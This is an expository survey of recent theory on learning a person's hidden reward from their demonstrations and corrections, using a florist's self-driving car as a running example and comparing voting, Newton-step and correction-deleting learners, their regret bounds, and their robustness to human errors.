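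The answer for arbitrary menus came from learners that combine votes from many candidate rewards. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers questions with several right answers. Its example is a language model trained on worked solutions to maths problems, where a single problem may have millions of acceptable solutions. After each answer, the learner sees one right answer but gets no feedback on whether its own was also right.

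Suppose first that the learner has a finite list of N candidate rewards, each of which accepts some answers and rejects the rest. The learner can keep making mistakes if it follows just any candidate that fits the demonstrations. If one candidate accepts only the main road and another accepts every route, a florist who always takes the main road never contradicts the second, so a learner that follows the second may drive past the school every day.

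Majority voting works in that example but not in general. Take 21 candidates and ten rounds with two possible answers, a and b. The true reward accepts only b, and the human shows b every time. In each round, a different two of the other 20 candidates accept only a, and the remaining 18 accept both. In the first round a gets 20 votes and b gets 19, so the learner wrongly answers a. The demonstration then rules out only the two candidates that rejected b. This repeats with 19 candidates, then 17, and so on, until the learner has made ten mistakes. In general, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to N, whereas the halving algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes when it receives feedback on whether each yes-or-no answer was right.

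The remedy is to give the candidates weights, which all start at 1. The learner gives the answer whose supporters have the most weight in total. After seeing the human's answer, it updates each candidate:

- If the candidate rejects the human's answer, its weight becomes zero.
- If it accepts the human's answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.
- If it accepts both, its weight stays the same.

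In the example, the true reward has a weight of 2 after the first mistake and ties with the two candidates that accept only a. If the learner breaks the tie wrongly, the true reward's weight rises to 4, and b wins every later vote. The learner makes at most two mistakes instead of ten.

When the learner is wrong, it doubles the weight of the candidates that accept only the human's answer and deletes those that accept only its own. The deleted group had at least as much weight as the other group had before doubling, since otherwise the human's answer would have won the vote. The total weight, which starts at N, therefore never grows. The true reward is never deleted, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed N, so M ≤ log₂ N.

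Joshi and colleagues extend the method to rewards between 0 and 1, where the regret is of order log N if the human's answers are optimal.

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) showed in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that the list can also be infinite. Their learner has to name new members of an unknown set after seeing some examples, but they note that the result also applies to lists of rewards. The learner gives later candidates smaller starting weights, so that the total stays finite, and adds them to the vote gradually. If candidate i starts with a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), the weights add up to 1. If the learner considers the first 2ᵗ candidates in round t and candidate 1,000 is the true one, that candidate misses the first nine rounds. Its weight can then double at most 19 times, so the learner makes at most 28 mistakes. In general, the limit is of order log i when candidate i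 is the true one.

But a florist's dislike of the school can be any number between −1 and 1, and no list contains all of these numbers. If each had a positive starting weight, the total would be infinite.

### Every tolerance in one vote

The obvious approach, using a fine grid of rewards, again gives a bound of order d·log T at best. One reward on the grid will be close to θ*, but if it misjudges losses by up to ε, the learner is only guaranteed to make few mistakes larger than 2ε. The smaller losses may add up to 2εT. A finer grid lowers this sum but has more candidates.

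In August 2026, Dewasurendra solved this problem by letting grids of every fineness vote together. Divide all losses by the largest possible one, so that they lie between 0 and 1. The learner then works as follows:

1. For each scale j = 1, 2, 3, …, it chooses a finite list of Nⱼ rewards. For every possible θ*, at least one reward on the list must estimate every loss to within εⱼ = 2⁻ʲ⁻¹.
2. Each reward on the list becomes a test, which accepts an option if the reward puts its loss at εⱼ or less. Each test at scale j starts with weight 2⁻ʲ/Nⱼ, so all the weights add up to 1.
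3. The learner recommends the option that the tests with the most total weight accept.
4. It sees the human's choice and deletes, doubles or keeps each weight by the rule above.

The proof has two lemmas. The first is that the total weight never grows, for the same reason as before. Voting separately at each scale would not be enough, because different scales might produce different winners and the learner can recommend only one option.

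The second lemma concerns the test at scale j whose reward is closest to θ*. The human's choice has a true loss of zero, so its loss under this reward is at most εⱼ, and the learner never deletes the test. If the test also accepts the learner's option, that option's true loss is at most εⱼ + εⱼ = 2⁻ʲ. So whenever the true loss exceeds 2⁻ʲ, the test rejects the learner's option and the test's weight doubles.

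Let M(2⁻ʲ) be the number of rounds with loss above 2⁻ʲ. The test's weight is then at least 2⁻ʲ/Nⱼ multiplied by 2 to the power M(2⁻ʲ), and it can't exceed the total of 1. Taking logarithms gives

M(2⁻ʲ) ≤ log₂ Nⱼ + j for every j at once.

No step uses the number of rounds, and the learner has no tolerance to choose. By the layer cake identity, the regret is the area under M(u). Losses between 2⁻ʲ and twice that value form a slice of width 2⁻ʲ, so

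total loss ≤ the sum of 2⁻ʲ · (log₂ Nⱼ + j) over all j.

For rewards and options of length at most 1, a list of (3 · 2ʲ⁺¹)ᵈ rewards is enough, and its logarithm grows in proportion to d·j. The widths shrink much faster than this logarithm grows, so the sum is finite. No loss can exceed 2, and converting back to the original units gives a limit of about 9.2d + 4 for finite menus. The table shows how this limit is calculated for ten preferences.

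| Range of losses | Limit on rounds with loss above the lower end | Contribution to the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 36 | 36.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 47 | 23.9 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 58 | 14.7 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 69 | 8.7 |
| 0.0625 to 0.125 | 80 | 5.1 |
| All smaller losses | no limit | 6.4 |
| Total | | 95.7 |

The car can therefore lose at most 96 in total, no matter how many deliveries it makes. Task rewards don't change the lists, because a known R affects the losses under any two candidate rewards in the same way.

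The limit on mistakes still holds if the human demonstrates only after losing more than a fixed tolerance, because the learner can ignore the rounds without a demonstration. The limit on regret no longer holds, because the small losses in those rounds may continue forever.

Dewasurendra also uses random signs, as before, to prove a lower bound of d/2 for problems where the worst possible loss is 1. The general theorem therefore has the right dependence on d. But the reward vector in the proof again has length √d, so the gap between √d and d remains for vectors of length at most 1.

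The theorem requires only a finite list at each scale, with a length that doesn't grow too quickly. Rewards therefore don't have to be linear, an assumption that has described real doctors and real corrections of robots poorly. For a neural network with bounded weights, the regret bound is proportional to the number of weights times a logarithm that depends on the network's size limits.

### An adversary and some film ratings

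Two tests used problems small enough to run the vote exactly. In the first, θ* was a direction in the plane, each menu had two options, and in each of 512 rounds an adversary looked for the menu that would give the current learner the largest loss. The table gives the total loss, averaged over 12 choices of θ*, with losses scaled to at most 1.

| Learner | Average total loss |
|---|---|
| One vote over nine scales | 2.07 |
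| Only the tests with tolerance 1/4 | 88.92 |
| Only the tests with tolerance 1/32 | 21.32 |
| Best single tolerance for each θ*, chosen afterwards | 2.00 |

The vote did almost as well as a learner that had known the best tolerance in advance.

The other test used MovieLens, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings. Dewasurendra first fitted a model that describes each film by two features and an overall popularity, and each user by a weight for each feature. For each of the ten users with the most ratings, the learner knew everything except the direction of that user's weight vector, which is a single angle. In each of 256 rounds, the learner recommended one of ten films the user had rated, then saw which of the ten the user had rated highest.

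That film wasn't always the best according to the fitted model, which defined the losses, so the learner used a softer version of the vote that never deletes a test. Its total loss averaged 3.53 per user, compared with 7.74 for a proper learner, which kept a single estimate of the direction, and 14.82 for always taking the film with the highest rating. The vote did better than the ratings for all ten users and better than the proper learner for seven. Once the model had been fitted, running the learners for all ten users took under two seconds of computing time.

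These results show that the vote can handle choices from real data, but they don't show that people would prefer its recommendations. The fitted model was treated as the users' true preferences, and nobody checked how well it predicted ratings that weren't used to fit it. The test also had only one unknown angle per user, so it provides little evidence about problems with many preferences.

### The price of the vote

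With one unknown angle, the number of tests grows only in proportion to T, and each user in the MovieLens experiment needed 4,810 tests. In general, the number grows roughly like T to the power d. For ten preferences and a thousand rounds, the finest list alone can have almost 10³⁸ tests, and the learner would have to consult all of them in every round. Dewasurendra leaves open whether a faster method can replace the vote on arbitrary menus.

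The learner also has no single estimate of θ*, and the option it recommends may not be the best under any reward. Suppose there are three routes and three candidate rewards. Under each candidate, a different route is best and worth 0.1, while the other two are worth −0.05. A fourth option, picking one of the three routes at random, is worth 0 under every candidate. Each candidate's test has a tolerance of 0.125, so it accepts the best route and the random choice, which loses 0.1, but rejects the other two routes, which lose 0.15. If the three tests have equal weight, the learner recommends the random choice because all three tests accept it, while only one accepts each route.

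Under any linear reward, though, the random choice is worth the average of the three routes, so it can't be better than the best one. A proper learner would recommend it only if the routes tied. The florist may be content with such recommendations because their total loss is limited. But if she wants to check or correct the car's estimate of how much she dislikes the school, the vote doesn't provide one.

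## September–November 2026: the smallest possible regret and finitely many mistakes

Dewasurendra's vote limits regret to order d for any number of rounds, but it uses an enormous number of tests and keeps no estimate of θ*. A month later, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, also limited regret to order d, but with a proper learner. It keeps a single guess c, uses no randomness, and needs only about d² steps per round besides finding the best option.

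They work with the cutting-plane game from 2021. After each disagreement, the learner receives a unit vector v that points from its option towards the human's. Its penalty is r = (θ* − c)·v, which it does not observe. If θ* and all options have length at most 1, the regret is at most twice the total penalty. This length limit applies until the last part of this section.

### Steps that shrink fast enough

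Like the online Newton step, the learner keeps a matrix A that records earlier corrections and shortens its steps in familiar directions. A starts as the identity matrix and c as zero. Each correction changes them as follows:

s = √(v·A⁻¹v), new A = A + (τ/s)·vvᵀ, new c = c + α·(new A)⁻¹v,

with τ = 1/(6d) and α = 1/(2√3·d). The number s is the length of v as measured by A⁻¹. It is 1 at first and becomes small in directions that the human has often corrected. The Newton step adds each correction to its matrix with a fixed weight. Here the learner divides by s, so a familiar direction gains more weight each time. Cai and colleagues call this *self-normalization*. On the florist's wedding morning, the guess moves from (0, 0) to (−0.09, 0.09).

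The proof tracks the distance D from c to θ* as measured by A, so that D² = (θ* − c)ᵀA(θ* − c). Each correction changes D² twice:

- The addition to A raises D² by (τ/s)·r². Since r is at most D·s, this is at most τDr. An induction shows that D never exceeds √3, which makes τD at most α, so the rise is at most αr.
- The move from c to its new position changes D² by at most −2αr + α²s².

Together these give the distance inequality

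new D² ≤ D² − αr + α²s².

D² starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative. Adding up all rounds therefore gives

α · (total of r) ≤ 1 + α² · (total of s²).

The remaining step is to bound the total of s². With a single preference, A is a number a, and s² = 1/a. Self-normalization makes a grow by τ√a per round, so √a grows by about τ/2 per round. Then s² shrinks like 1/t², and its total never exceeds a fixed limit of about 2/τ. If a instead grew by τ per round, s² would shrink like 1/(τt), and its total would grow like (ln T)/τ.

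For more preferences, earlier proofs used the logarithm of A's determinant, which is the sum of the logs of A's eigenvalues (its stretching factors in d perpendicular directions). Their log T came from this sum, which rises with every correction and has no upper limit. Cai and colleagues instead use the trace of A^(−1/2), which is the sum of 1/√λ over the eigenvalues λ. It starts at d because all d eigenvalues start at 1. Each correction lowers it by at least τs²/4, and it can't fall below zero, so the total of s² is at most 4d/τ = 24d², however long the learner runs.

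With this total, the right side of the sum above is at most 3, so the total penalty is at most 6√3·d, or about 10.4d, and the regret is at most 20.8d. For ten preferences, the car's regret over its lifetime is at most 208. The online Newton step has a smaller regret bound for about the first 26,000 rounds, after which its logarithmic term makes it larger than this one.

If all the menus lie in a k-dimensional part of the space, Cai and colleagues can give a regret bound that depends on k instead of d, even if the learner doesn't know k. The learner starts by assuming k = 1, then doubles that number and restarts whenever the corrections have covered as many dimensions as it assumed. Its regret is at most 84k. A florist in a town with a thousand streets whose deliveries only involve three of them would lose at most 252, compared with 20,785 under the general bound.

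### Comparing options instead of estimating the reward

The best upper bound was still a factor of √d above the lower bound of √d. Later in September, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) removed this factor with a randomized learner whose expected regret is at most 2²¹·√d.

When this learner sees a menu, it scores every option against every other, without keeping a guess of θ*. If the lane scores 0.2 against the school street, the school street scores −0.2 against the lane. The scores can be circular, as in rock, paper, scissors, so sometimes no option beats all the others. But the minimax theorem guarantees a lottery over the options that no single option beats on average. The learner finds such a lottery by linear programming and draws its recommendation from it. After seeing the human's choice, it changes its scores in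 favour of rewards under which that choice beats the options in the lottery.

The learner combines scores from many scales of accuracy, an idea Sakaue takes from Dewasurendra. Dewasurendra's lists must include a reward near every possible θ*, so the length of even the coarsest list grows exponentially with d. Sakaue replaces the lists with matrices that act on polynomials in d variables, and coarse comparisons need only polynomials of low degree. For a hundred preferences, the coarsest list has 12¹⁰⁰ rewards, a number whose natural logarithm is 248. The corresponding polynomials have degree at most 4 and form a space of 4.6 million dimensions, a number whose natural logarithm is only 15.

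The regret bound is proportional to a weighted sum of these logarithms over all scales, with weight 2⁻ᵏ on scale k. For a hundred preferences, the weighted terms rise from 15 to about 19 near 2ᵏ = 8, then shrink towards zero. In general, the largest terms are of order √d and occur where 2ᵏ is close to √d. The terms on either side shrink fast enough that the whole sum is also of order √d.

The constant 2²¹ is about two million, so the bound is below 20.8d only with more than ten billion preferences. Sakaue did not try to reduce the constant. The computation is also infeasible. For ten preferences, the finest matrix in the tenth round has about 4 × 10³⁸ rows. Sakaue proves that every round ends but gives no polynomial limit on its running time, and asks whether a polynomial-time learner can also achieve √d.

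Sakaue released the paper before polishing it because other results were appearing quickly. With AI assistance, Sakaue checked the main guarantee in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The check assumes some standard theorems from outside the paper.

### Why the learner should delete old corrections

Gupta and colleagues answered Sakaue's question in October. Their learner is deterministic and proper, has regret below 13√d, and runs in time polynomial in d and T. It differs from the learner of Cai and colleagues only in using heavier weights and in deleting a correction from A once the guess has moved far enough away.

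The older learner can't achieve √d because its steps are too short. Suppose there are a hundred preferences, θ* has length 1 and involves only the first of them, and every correction points in the same direction as θ*. No step is longer than α = 0.0029, so the guess needs at least 346 corrections to reach θ*.

Gupta and colleagues set α = 1/(3√d), which is 0.033 here. To control such long steps, they add each correction to A with weight 1/(8s²), a much larger weight than before. If these weights were permanent, each step in the same direction would be 8/9 as long as the last, so the guess would move a total of at most 9α, or 0.3, in that direction. The learner would incur a penalty of at least 0.7 in every round.

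We can picture the remedy on a sheet of paper, with the florist's number for the school on the horizontal axis and the number for the lane on the vertical one. The guess is a dot. A correction is an arrow that starts at the dot, and θ* lies on the side the arrow points to. The learner moves the dot and draws a strip across the paper at right angles to the arrow, centred on the dot's new position. While the dot stays inside the strip, the recorded correction slows its movement towards either edge. When the dot reaches an edge, the learner deletes the record.

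Suppose an earlier correction pointed east, so its strip runs north to south, and the record cuts the dot's eastward speed to a quarter. A new correction then points north-east. At first, the dot moves four centimetres north for every centimetre east. When it reaches the strip's edge, the learner deletes the record, and the dot turns north-east for the rest of its move. If several strips overlap, the dot turns at each edge it reaches.

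Slowing down makes sense near where the learner recorded the correction, since a long step might overshoot θ*. But if further corrections push the dot all the way to the edge, its old position is no longer a useful reference, and the record would only slow the dot down. Unlike the knowledge sets of cutting-plane methods, the strips don't enclose θ* or rule out any rewards.

In the example with a hundred preferences, the seventh correction moves the guess out of the first strip. After that, the learner deletes old records about as fast as it adds new ones, and the guess keeps moving at a little under half its initial speed. The table comes from applying the update rules to this example.

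| Learner | Corrections until the guess reaches θ* | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Light weights, short steps (Cai and colleagues) | about 490 | about 216 |
| Heavy weights, long steps, no deletion | never gets there | unlimited |
| Heavy weights, long steps, deletion (Gupta and colleagues) | about 60 | about 29 |

### Where the square root comes from

The proof again tracks D². Suppose the learner records a correction with weight γ when its guess is at c′ and deletes it when the guess is at q. Let e = (θ* − c′)·v be the distance still to go along v, and Δ = (q − c′)·v the distance covered between recording and deletion. Recording raises D² by γe², and deletion lowers it by γ(e − Δ)². The net effect is

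γe² − γ(e − Δ)² = 2γΔe − γΔ².

The square of e has cancelled, leaving only a term proportional to e, which the width of the strip limits. In Cai and colleagues' analysis the corresponding square does not cancel, so they have to keep the weights small. Each edge of the strip lies 4αs² from the middle, and γ = 1/(8s²), so 2γΔe is at most αe. The distance e is at most the penalty r, because the guess moved along v before the learner recorded the correction. That move lowered D² by about 2αr, so subtracting αe leaves at least αr towards the regret. The other term, −γΔ², offsets the α²s² term from the step.

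This is why the dot must turn exactly at the edge. If the learner deleted a record too early, Δ² would be too small to offset the step. If it checked only after the whole move, a long step could end far beyond the edge, and 2γΔe could exceed αr.

Some records are still in A when the learner stops. Each adds at most (9/8)·α²s² to the total. Since none of these records was ever deleted, the part of A that they form only grows, and the trace of its inverse starts at d and falls by at least s²/9 with each of them. Their total s² is therefore at most 9d. With α² = 1/(9d), we get

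α · (total of r) ≤ 1 + (9/8) · α² · 9d = 17/8.

The total penalty is at most (17/8)·3√d, or about 6.4√d, and the regret at most 12.75√d.

The following limits on regret all hold for any number of rounds.

| Learner | Limit on regret | d = 10 | d = 1,000 | Single guess? | Work per round, besides finding the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over all scales | 9.2d + 4 | 96 | 9,204 | no | exponential in d |
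| Self-normalized steps | 20.8d | 208 | 20,785 | yes | about d² |
| Matrix weights | 2²¹·√d | 6.6 million | 66 million | no | no polynomial limit known |
| Deleted corrections | 12.75√d | 40 | 403 | yes | about d²·log T |
| What some θ* costs any learner | at least √d | 3.2 | 32 | | |

The fourth row gives the average work for a version that doesn't record corrections with very small s. No one has yet shown whether a learner can achieve √d with work that doesn't depend on T.

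These bounds don't guarantee that a proper learner's guess is accurate. Gupta and colleagues prove only that c stays within about 1.46 of θ*, whereas a guess of zero is within 1.

*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, November 2026) extends the deletion method. For rewards of length at most 1 and a human who always chooses the best option, the regret is again of order √d. For other sets of rewards, the upper limit can be much smaller. It is of order log d if the human's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For a thousand weights, ln d is about 7 and √d about 32, before constants.

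 For a thousand such weights, ln d is about 7 and √d about 32, before constants.

### Proofs that AI systems found

Cai and colleagues state that Cogentic, an AI system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found their main result with no human input beyond the initial prompt. The researchers then verified the proofs, put the result into context and extended its applications. Seven of the ten researchers built Cogentic, and the other three proposed the problem.

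Gupta and colleagues report the same for the √d learner. Colosseum, an automated system built on Gemini 4, produced the first complete proof, which the researchers verified and edited. They also published the system's raw output and a Lean verification of all the results in the paper. Nobody outside these teams has confirmed how little help the systems had, but that doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, and both are short enough for a specialist to check by hand.

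### Finite regret with endless mistakes

A learner with finite regret can still choose differently from the human infinitely often if the losses shrink quickly enough. For example, losses of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never stop, but they add up to 1. Sakaue says that the September result does not guarantee finitely many suboptimal recommendations.

No learner can guarantee this for arbitrary tasks. Suppose nature draws the florist's number for the school at random between −1 and 0. Each morning the car can take either the main road or the school street followed by the main road, and nature sets R so that, given everything the car has learned so far, either route is equally likely to be better. Any car will then keep choosing the worse route half the time. But each of the florist's choices halves the range in which her number can lie, so the largest possible loss also halves every morning. On the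 first morning, her number is at most 0.5 away from the value at which the two routes tie. The school street has an occupancy of 0.5 on the route that includes it, so the car can lose at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Over all mornings, it can't lose more than 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5.

The learner does eventually stop making mistakes if the human also reveals the size of each loss. Cai and colleagues analyse a learner that always uses the shortest reward vector consistent with everything it has been told. Suppose the florist shows the car the lane on the wedding morning and tells it that its own route was worse for her by 0.15. The car can then work out that θ₂ − θ₁ is exactly 0.7, and its guess becomes (−0.35, 0.35). On the morning with the glass vases, it takes the lane, and she shows it the main road and again reports a loss of 0.15. This gives θ₂ = −0.1 and therefore θ₁ = −0.8, so the car knows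 her reward exactly after two corrections.

In general, each round with a loss gives the learner one exact equation in a new direction, so at most d rounds can have any loss. The total penalty is at most √d. The lower bound for the cutting-plane game is also √d, even with this extra information, because the learner still has to guess before it receives the answer.

### Menus of whole numbers

Without such information, the learner still makes only finitely many mistakes if the menus rule out arbitrarily small losses. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proves this for options that are vectors of whole numbers within a limited range, such as bouquets, when the human's best option is always unique. A mistake here is any round in which the learner's choice differs from the human's, however small the loss.

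Whole numbers in a limited range allow only finitely many differences δ between two options. The human's reward therefore has a smallest possible nonzero loss, but that loss can be tiny. If the florist values a rose at 0.501 and a tulip at 0.499, using the wrong flower loses her only 0.002. Kitaoka avoids this problem by requiring a *uniform margin*, which means that under some reward, not necessarily the human's own, the human's choice beats every other candidate by at least γ on every menu. If the florist only ever chooses between one rose and one tulip, a reward of 1 for roses and 0 for tulips leads to the same choices as hers, with γ = 1.

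This is enough because Novikoff's proof also works with this other reward in place of θ*. If that reward has length at most 1 and no two options are more than L apart, the preference perceptron makes at most L²/γ² mistakes. Kitaoka's bound for gradient descent has the same form.

Gradient descent usually shrinks its steps every round, so after a thousand rounds without a mistake, the learner would hardly react to its next one. Kitaoka's version shrinks the steps only after mistakes, which gives the paper its title. The online Newton step doesn't need this change because it already makes no update when δ is zero. Kitaoka shows that with a uniform margin, the regret of the online Newton step no longer grows with T.

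The limit on the number of mistakes can still be enormous. If options are described by ten yes-or-no features, coded as 0 or 1, Kitaoka's general guarantee is only that γ is at least about one in 16 million. The Newton step's total loss is then at most about 2,400, and its number of mistakes at most about 39 billion. If it did make that many mistakes, almost all of them would be tiny.

The learner of Gupta and colleagues does better on the same menus, although this comparison appears in neither paper. Its total loss is at most 64, because two options are never more than √10 apart. The proof also works if θ* is replaced by the reward that has the margin, so the learner makes at most 64/γ mistakes, or about a billion.

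γ shrinks much more slowly on M-convex menus, and for ten kinds of flower it is at least 0.11. Kitaoka's limits on mistakes are then polynomial in d, and the learner, unlike Oki and Sakaue's, doesn't have to compute a centroid. None of these guarantees would hold if the task reward R could take any value, because nature could then make two bouquets almost equally good, as it did with the two routes.

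### Back to a human who steps in only after mistakes

All the learners in this section see the human's choice in every round, but the florist in the 2017 protocol demonstrates only when she has lost more than ε. The following derivation, which is not in any of the papers, extends the √d bound to her case.

The learner ignores every round without a demonstration. In the others, R cancels as it did in 2017:

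(θ* − c)·δ ≥ (θ* + R)·δ > ε.

So each demonstration is a legal round of the cutting-plane game, and the losses in these rounds add up to less than 13√d. Each loss is larger than ε, so there are fewer than 13√d/ε mistakes.

How good this limit is depends on how strong the preferences can be. So far θ* has had length at most 1, so ten thousand preferences share the same total strength as ten. Amin and colleagues instead let each component reach 1 independently. The length of θ* can then be √d, which multiplies the regret bound by √d to give 13d and raises the limit on mistakes to 13d/ε. The coin-toss argument shows that no learner can avoid a loss of d on this scale, so regret of order d is the best possible. The table compares the limits on mistakes for ε = 0.1.

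| Learner | Length at most 1, d = 10 | Length at most 1, d = 10,000 | Components up to 1, d = 10 | Components up to 1, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron-style | 400 | 400 | 4,000 | 4 million |
| Ellipsoid | 812 | 738 million | 1,065 | 1.7 billion |
| Centroid | 80 | 80,000 | 80 | 80,000 |
| Deleted corrections | 411 | 13,000 | 1,300 | 1.3 million |

For rewards of length at most 1, the centroid's limit of 2.18·d·ln(4/ε) is lower than the new limit when there are ten preferences, but about six times as high when there are ten thousand. The perceptron-style learner's limit of 4/ε² doesn't depend on d, and it is lower than both when there are ten thousand preferences. The new limit is the lowest of the four only when the tolerance is below one ten-millionth and there are tens of trillions of preferences.

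In the units of 2017, the centroid has the lowest limit for every d and every tolerance up to 1, because ln(4/ε) grows much more slowly than 1/ε as ε shrinks. But computing the centroid exactly is impractical. Among the three learners whose updates take little computation, the new one has the lowest limit at ε = 0.1 when there are at least thirteen preferences.

The new learner's main advantage for the florist is that it limits how much she loses from her car's mistakes. With ten preferences and a reward of length at most 1, she loses less than 42 in total over the rounds in which she steps in, whether her tolerance is 0.1 or 0.001. The centroid's limit at 0.001 is 180 mistakes, each of which could mean a loss of up to 2. Neither limit covers the small losses she stays silent about.

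## 2018–2026: humans who choose badly, overlook mistakes or cannot undo them

A learner that keeps a knowledge set treats every demonstration as correct, so one bad demonstration can permanently mislead it. Suppose the florist's car records her choice between two possible routes on each of three mornings.

- On the first, the wedding morning, she is distracted and drives past the school instead of taking the lane. As in the earlier example, the car infers that θ₂ − θ₁ ≤ 0.4, which rules out θ*.
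- On the second, R is 0.6 for the school street, and she correctly takes the main road instead. The car infers that θ₁ ≤ −0.6. Together with the first inequality, this implies θ₂ ≤ −0.2, although θ₂ is really −0.1.
- On the third, R is 0.15 for the lane, and she correctly prefers it to the main road. The car infers that θ₂ ≥ −0.15.

No reward satisfies all three inequalities. The car can tell that one demonstration was wrong but not which, because any two of them are consistent. If she stepped in only after losing more than 0.1, the car wouldn't learn even that. She loses only 0.025 when it avoids the lane on the third morning, so she wouldn't step in and the car would go on avoiding it.

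Dewasurendra's vote has the same weakness in its basic form, since it deletes a test as soon as the human's choice fails it.

### What the repairs cost

Let Δ be the total loss of the human's own choices compared with the best options. A learner's regret against the best options is then Δ plus its regret against the human's choices. In general, no learner can avoid the Δ term. Sakaue and colleagues give the example of a human who always chooses the zero vector. These choices contain no information about θ*, so the learner's regret against the best options can grow in proportion to T.

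They therefore measure regret against what the human did. A bad choice can make z = (θ* − c)·δ negative, which breaks the proof for the online Newton step. But z can't fall below minus the human's loss in that round, because the learner's option is never better than the best one. So

z² ≤ Bz + 2B · (the human's loss).

They combine this with MetaGrad, an existing method that runs about ln T Newton steps with different step sizes in parallel and averages their estimates. Its total of z is at most of order √(d·ln T · total of z²) + d·ln T. Substituting the inequality puts the total of z on both sides, and solving for it gives regret of order

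d·ln T + √(Δ·d·ln T).

The learner doesn't need to know Δ. If the florist loses 0.015 a day for a million days, Δ is 15,000. With ten preferences, the formula gives about 1,577 ignoring constant factors, or 0.0016 a day on top of her own loss. For a single Newton step, Sakaue and colleagues can show only a bound proportional to Δ, which would allow the car to do worse than her by a fixed amount every day.

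Dewasurendra's repair never deletes a test. Instead, it multiplies a test's weight by 1 + γ if the test rejects the learner's option and by 1 − γ if it rejects the human's choice, where γ is a learning rate, not the discount factor. The total weight still never grows. With γ = ¼, a demonstration that wrongly counts against the best test at some scale allows the learner about 1.3 more mistakes at that scale.

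This bound limits the learner's loss relative to the best options, and it is of order d + Δ. For γ = ¼, Δ is multiplied by 7.7, so the learner might lose several times as much as the human it learns from. A finer set of scales lowers the multiple to 1 + η for any small η, but the d term then grows roughly like (d/η)·ln(1/η). The actual loss can be far below the bound. In the MovieLens test, the Δ term alone would have allowed an average loss of 115 per user, but the learner lost an average of 3.53.

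For bouquets and other M-convex menus, Oki and Sakaue count wrong choices instead of adding up their losses. Their learner records each comparison between two flowers as an arrow from the better one to the other. As long as the florist chooses correctly and no two flowers have the same value, the arrows never form a cycle. If they do, at least one choice was wrong, so the learner discards all its arrows and starts again. Each restart requires a new wrong choice, so C wrong choices cause at most C restarts, and the regret is of order (C + 1)·d·log d. The learner doesn't need C in advance. Regret is measured against the florist's actual choices, but measuring it against the best bouquets changes the bound only by a constant factor. The drawback is that a bouquet only slightly worse than the best can raise the bound as much as a terrible one.

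### Doing at least as well as the learner

Cai and colleagues point out that their bound of order d holds unchanged if the human does at least as well as the learner in every round. Regret then measures how much worse the learner does than the human.

This condition is easy to meet at first but becomes harder as the learner improves. On the wedding morning, the main road is a valid correction when the car proposes the school street, but once the car has learned to propose the lane, the main road is worse than the proposal by 0.05. If the car always proposed the best route, the florist could meet the condition only by never making a mistake.

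Cai and colleagues also cover rounds in which the human does worse. They let C be the total amount by which (θ* − c)·v falls below zero in those rounds, where v is the direction of the correction. If the learner knows an upper bound on C and shortens its steps accordingly, its total penalty in the cutting-plane game is at most 14d + 6C, and its regret is at most twice that.

The learner has to know this limit because its steps shrink so fast that their total length is finite. This made regret finite, but it also means an adversary could use bad feedback to push the guess so far from θ* that the remaining steps are too short to bring it back. Even if the adversary then answered honestly forever, the learner would still lose a fixed amount in every round.

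The learner of Gupta and colleagues, which deletes old corrections, can tolerate corrupted feedback without being given C. They state a bound of order √d + C and explain which line of the proof changes. A bad round can add up to three times its corruption to the penalty, so the total is at most about 6.4√d + 3C. With ten preferences, that is about 20 + 3C, compared with 140 + 6C for the older learner. They chose to leave the full argument out of the paper, but it is in the raw output of the AI system that found the original proof.

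In November, Sakaue replaced d·ln T in the bound of January 2025 with √d. The regret against the human's choices is then of order √d + √(Δ·√d), and against the best options it is of order √d + Δ. The algorithm combines learners that assume different amounts of error, and starts new ones in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It doesn't require Δ or T as input.

| Learner | Measure of the human's errors | Order of the regret | Regret measured against | Must know the amount of error? |
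|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Newton steps | total loss Δ | d·ln T + √(Δ·d·ln T) | what the human did | no |
| Restarts on M-convex menus | number of wrong choices C | (C + 1)·d·ln d | what the human did | no |
| Softer vote | total loss Δ | d + Δ | the best option | no |
| Self-normalized steps | total corruption C | d + C | what the human did | yes |
| Deleted corrections | total corruption C | √d + C | what the human did | no |
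| Combined learners, November 2026 | total loss Δ | √d + √(Δ·√d) | what the human did | no |

Purely random errors can do much less harm than these bounds suggest. Sakaue also studies contextual search, where the learner predicts a number and is told only whether the prediction was too high or too low. If each answer is wrong with probability (1 − κ)/2, the expected total error is of order √d/κ², and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Compared with perfect answers, this bound is only 1.6 times as large when answers are right 90% of the time, and 25 times as large when they are right 60% of the time. The total stays finite even though the number of wrong answers keeps growing, because random errors in opposite directions cancel out.

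### Errors that follow a pattern

Systematic errors don't cancel out, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that a learner can't work out how to correct for them from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. Any behaviour fits any reward if the planner is chosen to match. If the florist always avoids the school, she may dislike it and plan well, love it and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or care about nothing and follow a fixed routine.

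A preference for short explanations of a human's behaviour doesn't favour a realistic account of what she wants and where she fails. Once the learner has a description of her behaviour, it takes only a few more words to add that she wants exactly this behaviour, or that she wants the opposite and always fails. A realistic account is probably longer, because it contains more information than her behaviour does.

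Knowing the task rewards doesn't solve the problem either. Let θ be any other latent reward, and suppose a human with this reward always acts as if θ* − θ were added to it. In every task, with reward R, this human maximises θ + (θ* − θ) + R = θ* + R, exactly as a human with latent reward θ* would. For example, the florist might not mind the school but avoid it out of habit, giving up as much as 0.8 in task reward to do so. The car would learn the habit, and its regret could grow without bound under her real reward even though it stays finite under the one she appears to have.

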